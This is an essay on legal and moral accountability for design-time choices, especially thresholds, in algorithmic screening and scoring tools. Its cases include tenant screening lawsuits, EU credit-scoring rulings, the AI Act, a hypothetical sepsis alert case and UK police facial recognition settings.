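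The analogy is imperfect because an insurer normally decides for itself whom to cover, whereas CrimSAFE applied WinnResidential's rule. It fits better when the vendor's own criteria exclude an applicant. CoreLogic groups traffic accidents with vandalism, and that grouping could lead a landlord who meant to exclude only vandals to turn someone away over a traffic accident. Mikhail's case did not test this argument, because he was charged with theft and CoreLogic classified the charge as theft.

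The Department of Justice wanted the court to consider practice as well as formal control, including how often landlords depart from CrimSAFE's results and how CoreLogic markets the product. This resembles Chang's test of "decisional weight" for hiring tools and has the same drawback, which is that the answer can differ between customers. CoreLogic says its customers often accepted applicants whose records CrimSAFE had found, so the same software might cause denials at one landlord and only inform decisions at another.

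### How the ruling compares with Workday

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Lin distinguished vendors that apply a customer's criteria "in a rote way" from those that take part in the decision. CrimSAFE is close to the first kind, because it compared the age of a charge with a number of years that WinnResidential supplied. Workday's match scores, as the applicants describe them, are closer to the second, because employers don't write the model that produces them. The two rulings are therefore more consistent than their results suggest, although the Second Circuit did not mention Workday.

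The Workday and CoreLogic rulings answer different legal questions, however. Federal employment law covers employers and their agents, so Judge Lin asked whether Workday could be an agent. Housing law can cover anyone, so the Second Circuit asked who caused the denial. Judge Lin also had to assume that the applicants' allegations were true, while the judges in the CoreLogic case had evidence from a trial.

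Giving customers more control over a tool's settings may strengthen the vendor's defence in a housing case but weaken it in an employment case. WinnResidential's control over the settings protected CoreLogic because it made the landlord's choices the direct cause of the denial. In agency law, however, a customer's control is part of what makes a vendor its agent, and Chang uses Workday's settings to argue that Workday is one. The plaintiffs in Connecticut made a similar argument about CoreLogic, but Judge Bryant found no agency relationship.

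### SafeRent and its own score

CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions is now called SafeRent Solutions, and under that name it faced a lawsuit in Massachusetts over a different product, the SafeRent Score, which is the company's own rating of an applicant. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Order Certifying Class for Settlement Purposes* (2024) indicates that the landlord sets a threshold and SafeRent compares the score with it to recommend accepting the applicant, accepting with conditions or declining.

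In 2021, Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher (a public rent subsidy), applied for an apartment near Boston. Her screening score fell below the landlord's threshold, though her references could show 16 years of on-time rent payments. According to *A Home for Digital Equity*, a law review article that contrasts the two cases, she blamed the low score on debts unrelated to renting. She and another applicant, Monica Douglas, argued that the score discriminated against Black and Hispanic voucher holders. Non-rental debts may be a poor guide to whether a voucher holder will pay the rent, since the subsidy covers part of it, but a landlord who sees only the total score can't remove them from the calculation.

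| | CrimSAFE | SafeRent Score | Workday's match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the criteria | Landlord, within CoreLogic's categories | SafeRent | Workday's model, applied to the employer's job posting |
| Who sets the cutoff | Landlord | Landlord | Employer, by choosing which labels to consider |
| What staff can see | "Record(s) Found", and the record if the landlord allows it | A recommendation based on the score | A label from "strong" to "low" |
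| Outcome for the vendor | Won after trial and appeal | Settled | Undecided |

SafeRent argued that it should not be liable because landlords made the final decisions, according to Fortune (2024). The Massachusetts judge refused to dismiss the housing discrimination claims in July 2023, the same month Judge Bryant accepted a similar defence from the same company. The Massachusetts judge was testing a complaint, while Judge Bryant was weighing trial evidence. The source of the criteria also differed, which could matter under the Second Circuit's reasoning. A landlord who follows a score whose components it can't examine looks more like a "mere conduit" than WinnResidential did, although the landlord's choice of threshold would still count in SafeRent's favour.

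No court decided that question, because the parties settled for about $2.3 million. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts approved the settlement in November 2024 (*Final Approval Order*, 2024). Up to $1.175 million was for Massachusetts voucher holders whom landlords had turned down because of their scores, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*.

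The settlement also bars SafeRent, for at least five years, from giving landlords a score or a score-based recommendation to accept or decline a voucher holder, unless outside experts have validated the model for fairness. Landlords instead get the background information and have to assess it themselves. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) adds that customers who request a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher, so the restriction depends partly on landlords' honesty. According to Cohen Milstein, the plaintiffs' law firm, an independent organisation that the plaintiffs accept must validate any new screening score SafeRent introduces.

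These terms remove the vendor's recommendation but don't prevent a landlord from writing a strict rule of its own. A landlord could still reject every voucher holder with old debts, and a tenant who challenged that rule would have to sue the landlord.

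## Credit scores in Europe: when the score counts as the decision

SafeRent's settlement left open whether a company that rates applicants shares in the decision when a landlord follows its rating. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, answered a similar question about credit in December 2023. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be the decision, even if another company refuses the loan.

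The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerns OQ, a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. To calculate how likely someone is to repay a loan, for example, SCHUFA puts them in a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the group has.

OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, saying that these were trade secrets and that its customers made the decisions. But a lender generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score, so it could not have told her either. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint.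 She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret the law.

### Article 22 and the missing explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) reads this as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on the person's explicit consent, or authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. Even then, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

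The court rejected the view that only the lender makes a decision, which would have meant that SCHUFA owed OQ none of this. It interpreted "decision" broadly, to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The remaining condition was a significant effect on the person. For this, the court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The court concluded that producing a score is already an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

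The court wanted to close a gap in protection. If Article 22 covered only the lender's refusal, only the lender would have a duty to explain the score, and it would not know how the scoring company had produced it. A lender could also have an employee sign each refusal and argue that the decision was no longer solely automated. Article 22 might then not apply to either company.

In the CoreLogic case, the landlord's own choices kept the denial from being attributed to the vendor, but in the SCHUFA case the agency was held responsible because the lender relied on its score. Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 falls on the agency as well as the lender.

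The ruling barely addresses the lender's threshold. Suppose an agency gives an applicant a 92% chance of repaying. One lender earns €100 on a loan that is repaid and loses €1,900 on one that isn't, so it breaks even at a 95% chance of repayment and turns her down. Another charges more interest, earns €200 or loses €1,800, and breaks even at 90%, so it accepts her. If both lenders follow the score closely, the agency has made an automated decision about her each time, although the outcomes differ only because of the lenders' thresholds.

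### How strongly a lender must rely on the score

The CJEU didn't say how much reliance is enough. "Draws strongly" comes from the question the Wiesbaden court asked, and elsewhere the judgment refers to a score that plays a "determining role". Neither phrase requires the score to be the lender's only consideration. *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score* (2023), the law firm Noerr's summary on the day of the ruling, relates the court's doubts to scores that companies later use as the "sole basis" for their decisions, which is narrower than what the court held.

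A high refusal rate among people with low scores is weak evidence that the bank relies on the score, because it might have refused many of them anyway on account of their income. Comparing applicants just above and just below the bank's threshold, as was done at Stanford's hospital, would be more informative. If the bank approves 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, the score is almost certainly driving its decisions.

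But the lender holds these figures, and neither the applicant nor the agency can normally see them. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply with its principles, which arguably gives an agency reason to find out how its customers use its scores. Whether a score counts as the decision may also differ from one customer to the next, as with Chang's test for hiring software.

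A token review by the lender probably doesn't help the agency. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, notes that the words "based solely on automated processing" have long caused concern. In the SCHUFA judgment, the court applied those words to the calculation of the score, which involves no human review. If a bank employee then approves every refusal the score suggests, the bank still draws strongly on the score. Only a review that often changes the result would weaken the case against the agency. The care management doctors' choices suggest that a formal right to overrule a score doesn't show that reviewers often use it.

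The law is less clear for a bank that calculates its own scores. The court's argument about a gap in protection depended on there being three parties, because one company held the information about the score and another refused the applicant. A bank that does both has all the information, but it could still claim that an employee's signature makes the decision human. The SCHUFA judgment doesn't directly settle whether that claim would succeed.

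### What the court left to Germany

Once a score counts as an automated decision, the agency needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. The Wiesbaden court thought the only German law that might authorise SCHUFA's scoring was Paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. It requires a scientifically recognised statistical method and data that are demonstrably relevant, and it bars scores that rely only on a person's address. It also limits which unpaid debts can count. For example, an uncontested debt can count after two written reminders and a warning that a credit agency may take it into account.

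The Wiesbaden judges doubted that Paragraph 31 was enough, because it regulates the use of a score and not its creation. Like SCHUFA, the German legislature had assumed that the important decision comes when somebody uses the score. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the provision could authorise the scoring and whether it contained the necessary safeguards. If not, SCHUFA would be violating the prohibition in Article 22.

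The safeguards are also awkward to apply when two companies are involved. Someone at SCHUFA could correct a wrong entry and recalculate OQ's score, but approving the loan was up to the bank, whose staff could not check the calculation. Real human intervention might therefore require both companies to act, and the judgment doesn't explain how they would coordinate.

### The right to an explanation

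In the next case, a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. But the information the agency gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

In October 2019, an Austrian court found that the agency had not given CK a proper explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, refused to act, saying the agency had already done enough, although it had disclosed nothing more. CK challenged the refusal, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and a year's worth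 of other scores, so that she could check the agency's account.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. For instance, an agency could tell someone that her score was 61 and would have been 68 if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

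That explanation is more useful than a formula to most people, but it may not show what would have got CK the contract. Three years at the address would have been enough if the operator required a score of 65, but not if it required 70. The agency may not know the operator's threshold. The GDPR also entitles people to know the "envisaged consequences" of the processing, which might include the threshold, but the Austrian court had not asked about that part of the law.

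An agency can no longer refuse access simply by calling its method a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies when the information includes other people's data. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the interests have to be weighed case by case.

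This is a sensible compromise, since an official can check a formula that would mean little to the applicant and that competitors would like to have. It is also slow, as the CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian court first found in CK's favour, and enforcement was still up to the court in Vienna.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

While the GDPR mostly gives rights to the person affected, the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for the companies that build and use "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud.

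The act calls the vendor the "provider" and the deploying organisation the "deployer". It divides the main duties as follows:

| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Meet quality criteria for training and test data | Ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Assign people with competence, training, authority and support |
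| Records | Write technical documentation for the authorities | Keep the logs it controls, usually for at least six months |
| Operation | Supply instructions for use | Follow them, monitor the system, and report risks |
| People affected | | Tell them that the system is in use |

The provider has to make oversight possible, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, and the deployer has to put suitable people in charge of it, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Compliance is hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional testing methods don't easily cover requirements such as keeping staff aware that they tend to rely too much on the system. If staff rarely override the tool, it might be accurate, or they might not be paying attention.

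The division of duties between provider and deployer assumes that the deployer has the system. SCHUFA builds and operates its scoring system and sells the scores, so it may be both provider and deployer. It is less clear whether a bank that only receives a score is "using an AI system under its authority", the act's definition of a deployer as quoted by VDE, a German technology association. If it isn't, the duty to assign competent overseers falls on SCHUFA, whose staff don't decide on loans, and the AI Act reopens part of the gap that the CJEU closed. In June 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, said that the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on responsibilities along this chain of companies.

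### When the deployer becomes the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* transfers the provider's duties to a deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a bank would become the provider of a credit-scoring system if it bought a model that predicts which customers will open a marketing email and then used it to refuse loans.

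The original vendor then stops being the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the new provider. Amendments in 2026 specified that this includes sharing technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. A vendor can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

Moving a threshold would usually not make a bank the provider, because it would usually not count as a substantial modification. The act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If the vendor designed the threshold to be adjustable, it foresaw the change. Retraining the model on data about the bank's own customers is a harder case and may depend on whether the vendor planned for it.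 The AI Office's forthcoming guidelines also cover substantial modification.

### When the duties apply

None of these provider and deployer duties applies to credit scoring yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | Date |
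|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities, if already on the market | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the design, not just the copies already sold, so a vendor that sells a single copy by 1 December 2027 can keep selling that design afterwards. This spares companies from certifying old products again, but it also gives them a reason not to fix a flawed design. If a vendor discovered in 2028 that its model predicted the wrong target, correcting it could make all the duties apply.

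Article 22 and the two CJEU rulings apply now, whatever the AI Act's timetable.

### Whether anyone has to justify the threshold

Annex IV of the AI Act requires the provider's technical file to include the key design choices and the reasons for them. A vendor that builds in or recommends a threshold would probably have to record why. The file is for regulators, however, and applicants have no general right to read it.

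A lender that chooses its own threshold has no comparable duty. It must follow the vendor's instructions, which could restrict its choice, and Article 27 requires it to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. That assessment would be a good place to explain why the lender accepts applicants at 90% and not at 95%, but Article 27 doesn't require an explanation. The 2026 amendments require the AI Office to produce a template questionnaire for these assessments, and the office could include a question about the choice of threshold.

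The GDPR doesn't fill the gap either. CK can find out how Dun & Bradstreet arrived at her score, but neither CJEU ruling requires the mobile operator to tell her why it considered that score too low for a €10-a-month contract.

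## Who should answer for a decision made at design time

Courts disagree about who answers for a design-time decision. CoreLogic won because its customer had chosen the settings, while the EU's court rejected SCHUFA's defence because lenders relied heavily on its score. Workday's case is undecided. Each result depends on the wording of a particular law, which can settle who has to pay or disclose but not who ought to answer or why.

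Answering for a decision can mean explaining it, taking the blame for it or paying for the harm it causes, and different people may have to do each. A hospital's insurer, for example, may pay for a mistake that nobody at the insurer made. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) adopts a related distinction between responsibility and accountability in organisations that use algorithms. A manager can usually delegate responsibility, which is the obligation to do a task properly, but usually not accountability, which is liability for making sure that someone does it.

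### Knowledge, control and a real alternative

Aristotle thought that force and ignorance can excuse what a person does. The political theorist Dennis Thompson applied this idea to government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), arguing that officials are responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold an agent responsible only if it faces a choice that matters morally, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes.

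Three conditions cover most of this common ground. The person knew, or should have known, what the choice was likely to do. They had control, so a different choice would have changed what happened. They also had a real alternative, with a burden that others could fairly expect them to bear.

The words "should have known" matter, because otherwise anyone could escape responsibility by not asking. In *Culpable Ignorance*, Holly Smith (1983) gives the example of a doctor who damages a baby's eyes with too much oxygen because he hasn't read the journal article that warned against it. He doesn't know he is doing harm, but he is to blame for not knowing. Philosophers disagree about whether he is to blame only for failing to read the article or also for the injury.

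The third condition is also disputed. Harry Frankfurt (1969) imagined a man who freely decides to do something, unaware that someone else would have forced him to do it if he had hesitated. He had no alternative but still seems responsible. Cases like this are rare in hospitals, where the usual question is whether the alternative was reasonable. A nurse who could have checked one patient only by neglecting five others has a good excuse.

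### A patient who scored 24

Suppose Helen, 58, goes into hospital with a chest infection. The hospital's sepsis tool sends an alert when a patient's score reaches 25. Helen's peaks at 24 at two in the morning, so her nurse, Marta, gets no alert. Marta last checked her at ten and is due back at six. By six, Helen is confused and her blood pressure has collapsed. She spends three weeks in intensive care. Eighteen months earlier, a hospital committee had adopted the vendor's suggested threshold of 25 without trying any other value on the hospital's own records.

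Missing Helen doesn't prove that 25 was a bad choice. A threshold of 24 would have caught her, but it would also have produced more false alerts and still missed anyone who peaked at 23. Helen can fairly ask why the hospital chose 25 and what it thought it was giving up. If the committee had compared several thresholds and had good reasons for choosing 25, it would owe her an explanation but would probably not deserve blame.

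Patients ask this question. *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* (Benda, Desai and colleagues, 2026) discusses a tool that predicts depression after childbirth and recommends a referral when the risk is above 30%. One patient thought treatment started at 75 or 80 and asked, "what about those people in the middle?" A health professional considering a score of 32% didn't know whether to call the obstetrician, a social worker or a psychiatrist.

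The three conditions apply to the people around Helen as follows:

| | Knowledge | Control | Real alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | Saw neither the score nor the threshold | Over her own rounds, but not over the alert | Check Helen earlier and leave other patients waiting |
| Hospital committee | Could have tested several thresholds but didn't | Over the threshold | Test first, or choose another value |
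| Vendor | Knew the model, but not the hospital's staffing | Over the model and the suggested threshold | Tell buyers how to compare thresholds |

### Blaming the person at the bedside

There are reasons to hold Marta responsible. She was the last person who could have helped Helen, she knows the signs of sepsis, and Helen knows who she is. For *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulizio, Dua and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with 19 clinicians, developers and others at the Texas Medical Center in Houston. Some participants argued that clinicians are less likely to catch mistakes they don't have to answer for. Some also worried that sharing accountability would leave patients unsure who is responsible for their care.

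The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes the danger of this approach in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that in an automated system, the nearest human often absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its designers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators.

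Marta had even less to go on, because her screen showed nothing. The tool may also have made her less watchful. Adensamer and colleagues cite research in which people became complacent when a system failed to give advice it should have given. They also describe a laboratory study in which a system that had worked well began to give faulty recommendations, and every participant checked it less carefully than they should have. Installing an alert may therefore weaken the habits that would have led hospital staff to notice Helen without it.

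Under Elish's argument, professionals still have to answer for some of what they do. If Helen had already been confused at ten and Marta had ignored it because there was no alert, Marta would have to answer for that, because she would have had the information, the training and a doctor to call. She is responsible for what she could notice and do without the tool, but not for the choice of 25.

### The hospital that could not look inside

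The hospital is a better candidate. It bought the tool and set the threshold, and only its managers know how many nurses work at night. It can also keep checking the tool after installation. One clinician in Houston gave the example of a health system that installs a model and forgets about it. If the model breaks six months later and clinicians start prescribing the wrong treatment, the clinician said, the organisation is accountable too.

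A hospital that couldn't inspect a model has a good defence for some mistakes. For example, a hospital that bought a care management tool could not easily have discovered by itself that cost was the wrong target. But the committee didn't need to see inside the sepsis model to choose a threshold. It could have run the tool silently for some months and counted the missed cases and false alerts at 15, 20, 25 and 30, so its ignorance was avoidable, like that of Smith's doctor, who could have read the journal.

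This reply is less convincing for small hospitals. Suppose a hospital has 40 sepsis cases a year and finds that a threshold of 25 catches 62% of them. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 77%. With a thousand cases, as at Tufts, the margin is only about three points either way. A small hospital might have to test for years before it could tell two thresholds apart, and its only alternative may be to have no alerts. It could still pool its results with similar hospitals, or ask the vendor for theirs.

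### What the vendor can answer for

The vendor sees results from many hospitals and can correct a fault for all of them at once. Any bias in its model also reaches everyone the model scores, a problem Adensamer and colleagues call "wholesale bias".

But the vendor doesn't know how serious a false alert is on Marta's ward. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024) argue in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* that designers can never foresee every situation in which people will use their tools. They contrast the analyst, who builds a general method, with the decision-maker, who has learned from experience which cases are unusual. The decision-maker can't pass on all of that knowledge, because some of it doesn't fit into rules or statistics.

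They also argue that some responsibility moves from the decision-maker to the analyst when a tool becomes very effective. Their example is software that plans delivery routes. Someone who plans routes by hand can't find the shortest one, so the driver usually has some slack. Software that minimises distance removes the slack, and few analysts think to include the place where the driver wants to stop for lunch. The exhausting schedule that results may come from the analyst's habit of treating the shortest route as the best one, rather than from anything the client asked for.

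A vendor can therefore answer for its own choices without answering for those it couldn't make. It should be able to explain the target variable, the inputs and the suggested threshold. In Helen's case, the vendor suggested a threshold of 25 and left the rest to the hospital, whose committee assumed the vendor had already found the right number. Bellenguez and colleagues warn that when people divide responsibility, each side may believe a problem belongs to the other.

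### Whether the threshold was the hospital's own choice

So far "the hospital" has meant a few people on a committee. List and Pettit argue that an organisation can also be an agent in its own right, with views that aren't simply the sum of its members' views. Suppose the committee meets after Helen's illness to reconsider the threshold of 25. Its three members agree that 25 is right only if the nurses can't handle more alerts and a lower threshold would catch few extra cases.

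| | Nurses can't handle more alerts | Few extra cases | Keep 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head nurse | Yes | No | No |
| Data analyst | No | Yes | No |
| Medical director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each reason, but a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the committee wants a policy it can defend with reasons, it has to keep 25, although two of its three members think that is wrong. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure, including majority voting, can turn every possible set of consistent individual opinions into a complete and consistent group opinion if it treats all members alike and all questions alike. Organisations therefore need a way to form views that sometimes differ from what their members think, and on this account those views belong to the organisation.

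This doesn't yet show that a threshold picked by one team expresses what the hospital intends. In *The Corporation as a Moral Person*, Peter French (1979) judges an organisation's intentions by its own decision procedures. If the hospital's rules authorise the committee to configure clinical software, then the threshold of 25 is the hospital's policy, even if its chief executive has never heard of it. If a contractor left the vendor's value in place during installation and nobody had the job of choosing one, the hospital never formed a view about patients like Helen, so it can't be said to have intended to accept the risk to her. It failed by making no decision about a setting that affected every adult patient.

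Thompson distrusted collective responsibility because a group can take the blame without anyone in it having to answer. A fine on a public hospital also takes money from its patients. List and Pettit reply that individuals still answer for their own part when the group is blamed. They also worry about cases in which every individual has a fair excuse. For example, the analyst and the nurses may each have reasonably thought that the other had reviewed the threshold.

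Pettit's example of such a shortfall is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter case against the company collapsed because English law at the time required prosecutors to prove that one sufficiently senior person was guilty. If the law can hold the company itself responsible, its managers have a reason to assign someone to check the doors.

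### Many hands and long supply chains

So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson called this "the problem of many hands". He preferred to judge each person by what they contributed and what excuse they had, and he rejected blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone equally. Under his approach, one person's responsibility doesn't shrink just because others were involved.

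In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software and added three further obstacles to accountability. Developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them. She discusses the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. The causes included programming errors, the removal of hardware safety devices and the manufacturer's poor response to early reports.

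*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that the problem changes when the contributors work for different companies linked by flows of data. Each company can see only part of the chain, and the paper calls the limit of its view an "accountability horizon". Suppose the laboratory serving Helen's hospital changes the format of one blood test result. The sepsis model reads the new entry as missing, and Helen scores 24 instead of 27. The laboratory doesn't know that a sepsis model uses its results, and the model's vendor doesn't know about the change. A review of the paper on the legal website Jotwell concludes that often nobody in such a chain can legitimately be held accountable for the result.

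That conclusion is too pessimistic about thresholds. The threshold was one number on a settings page, and somebody entered it or left it there, though it may be impossible to say who was responsible for everything that went wrong that night. Having many people involved is less of an obstacle to assigning responsibility when people ask about one design-time decision at a time, provided that someone recorded who made it.

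Sometimes the confusion helps people avoid responsibility. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham (2019) use the term "agency laundering" for cases where someone gives a process a role in producing an outcome and obscures their own responsibility by crediting the process with a quality such as neutrality or accuracy. If the hospital told Helen that the system had not identified her as high-risk, it would be laundering its agency, because the committee had decided what "high-risk" meant. The hospital could use the tool without laundering its agency by telling Helen that it had chosen 25, that this choice had excluded her, and why it had chosen that number.

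### The threshold for matching faces in Britain

In Britain, senior police raised a threshold in their photo-matching software to reduce racial error, then abandoned the change within weeks. The software, which the Home Office (the government department responsible for policing) bought from Cognitec, compares a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Police make about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test.

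The software scores how similar two faces are and lists the photographs that score above a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports how the software performed with pictures of 401 volunteers and a test database of about 180,000 images. In the table, "found" is the share of searches for people in the database that returned the right person. The other columns show how often the software returned someone else when the person searched for was not in the database.

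| Threshold | Found | False match, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

A false match harms someone whose photograph is in the database, rather than the unknown person in the picture. The person harmed may become a suspect and is usually of the same sex and ethnic group as the unknown person. The laboratory points out that the mix of people police search for can affect who appears in the results more than the software's bias does. But that bias can still be strong. By the laboratory's own figures, if searches followed the pattern of arrests, about 1% of them would be for Black women, yet Black women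 would make up 9% of the false top matches at a threshold of 0.70.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian based on internal police documents. The National Police Chiefs' Council, through which chief officers coordinate national policy, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be about 10,500 fewer searches with a result. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the higher threshold lasted only until the following month.

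The complaint is serious, because a lost lead may mean that police don't find a rapist. But it is unclear how many of the lost leads were good. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold all the way from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of the correct matches. If real searches worked the same way, most of the matches that disappeared were false. However, the test pictures were generally clear, and security camera pictures often aren't, so the higher threshold may have removed many correct matches too. The police could have found out by checking a sample of the lost matches against cases they had since solved.

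The police could also have chosen a threshold between 0.80 and 0.90, which may have been better. On the test pictures, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed 25 of every 27 false matches and lost 16 correct ones per 1,000 searches. Raising it to 0.90 removed the last two false matches and lost another 55 correct ones. These figures can't show which threshold police should use, because the real database is about 100 times as large as the test database, which gives each search more chances to find a lookalike.

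Under the three conditions, the chiefs' council has more to answer for than Helen's hospital committee. Its members knew about the bias because the government's testers had told them. They had enough control to raise the threshold nationally, and they had a real alternative, which they had just been using. The Home Office shares the responsibility because it bought the software and commissioned the tests. Cognitec designed the algorithm, but none of the published accounts suggests that it chose the setting.

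### The officers who check the match

The Home Office says the software makes no decisions. A trained operator must look at every match, and then an investigating officer reviews it and looks for other evidence. This defence places much of the responsibility on the last person to act.

Human review is probably a weak safeguard here. Allegheny's screeners corrected wrong scores using information that the tool had misread. But an officer who compares two faces is repeating the software's test, on a face the software picked from millions because it looked similar. The safeguard depends on the officer looking for other evidence, such as where the person was at the time.

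Inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know a facial recognition match was only intelligence and not evidence, and that some made too few further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the match and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

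Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that Thames Valley Police arrested a man named Choudhury after a facial recognition match. The force told him that bias in the technology might have led to his arrest, but concluded that the arrest wasn't racial profiling because officers had assessed the images themselves. Neither answer addressed the responsibility of whoever had decided how many false matches the system should produce.

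### Buying a tool as a way of making policy

*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) argues that public agencies make policy when they buy machine learning tools, though they treat the purchase like an order for office equipment. In the United States, an agency that changes a rule often has to publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons that a court can review, but it may do none of this when it buys a tool containing the same rule. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to identify the value judgments in a tool's design, consult technical experts and the public, and record their reasons. They also want tools that let staff see and challenge those judgments while using them.

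Allegheny County did some of this when it commissioned its child welfare tool. A small agency may lack the experts this approach requires, and a long process delays a tool that could help people. The approach also relies on duties that bind public bodies, so it wouldn't directly apply to a private hospital, an employer or a landlord.

In the British case, more careful procurement could have revealed the bias earlier. The Home Office upgraded the software in 2021, and Wilding and Boffey report that its tests the following year found more false matches for women than for men. But in the autumn of 2024, the threshold went up and came down again under the same contract, with no new purchase. Rules that treat procurement as policymaking would not have applied to either change unless they also covered later changes to important settings.

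### A name and a reason for each threshold

An easier remedy is to record who set each threshold, when and why. A useful record would also include a date for reviewing the choice and a table like the laboratory's, showing missed cases and false alarms at several settings and for different groups. The committee at Helen's hospital could not have completed such a record without doing the test it skipped.

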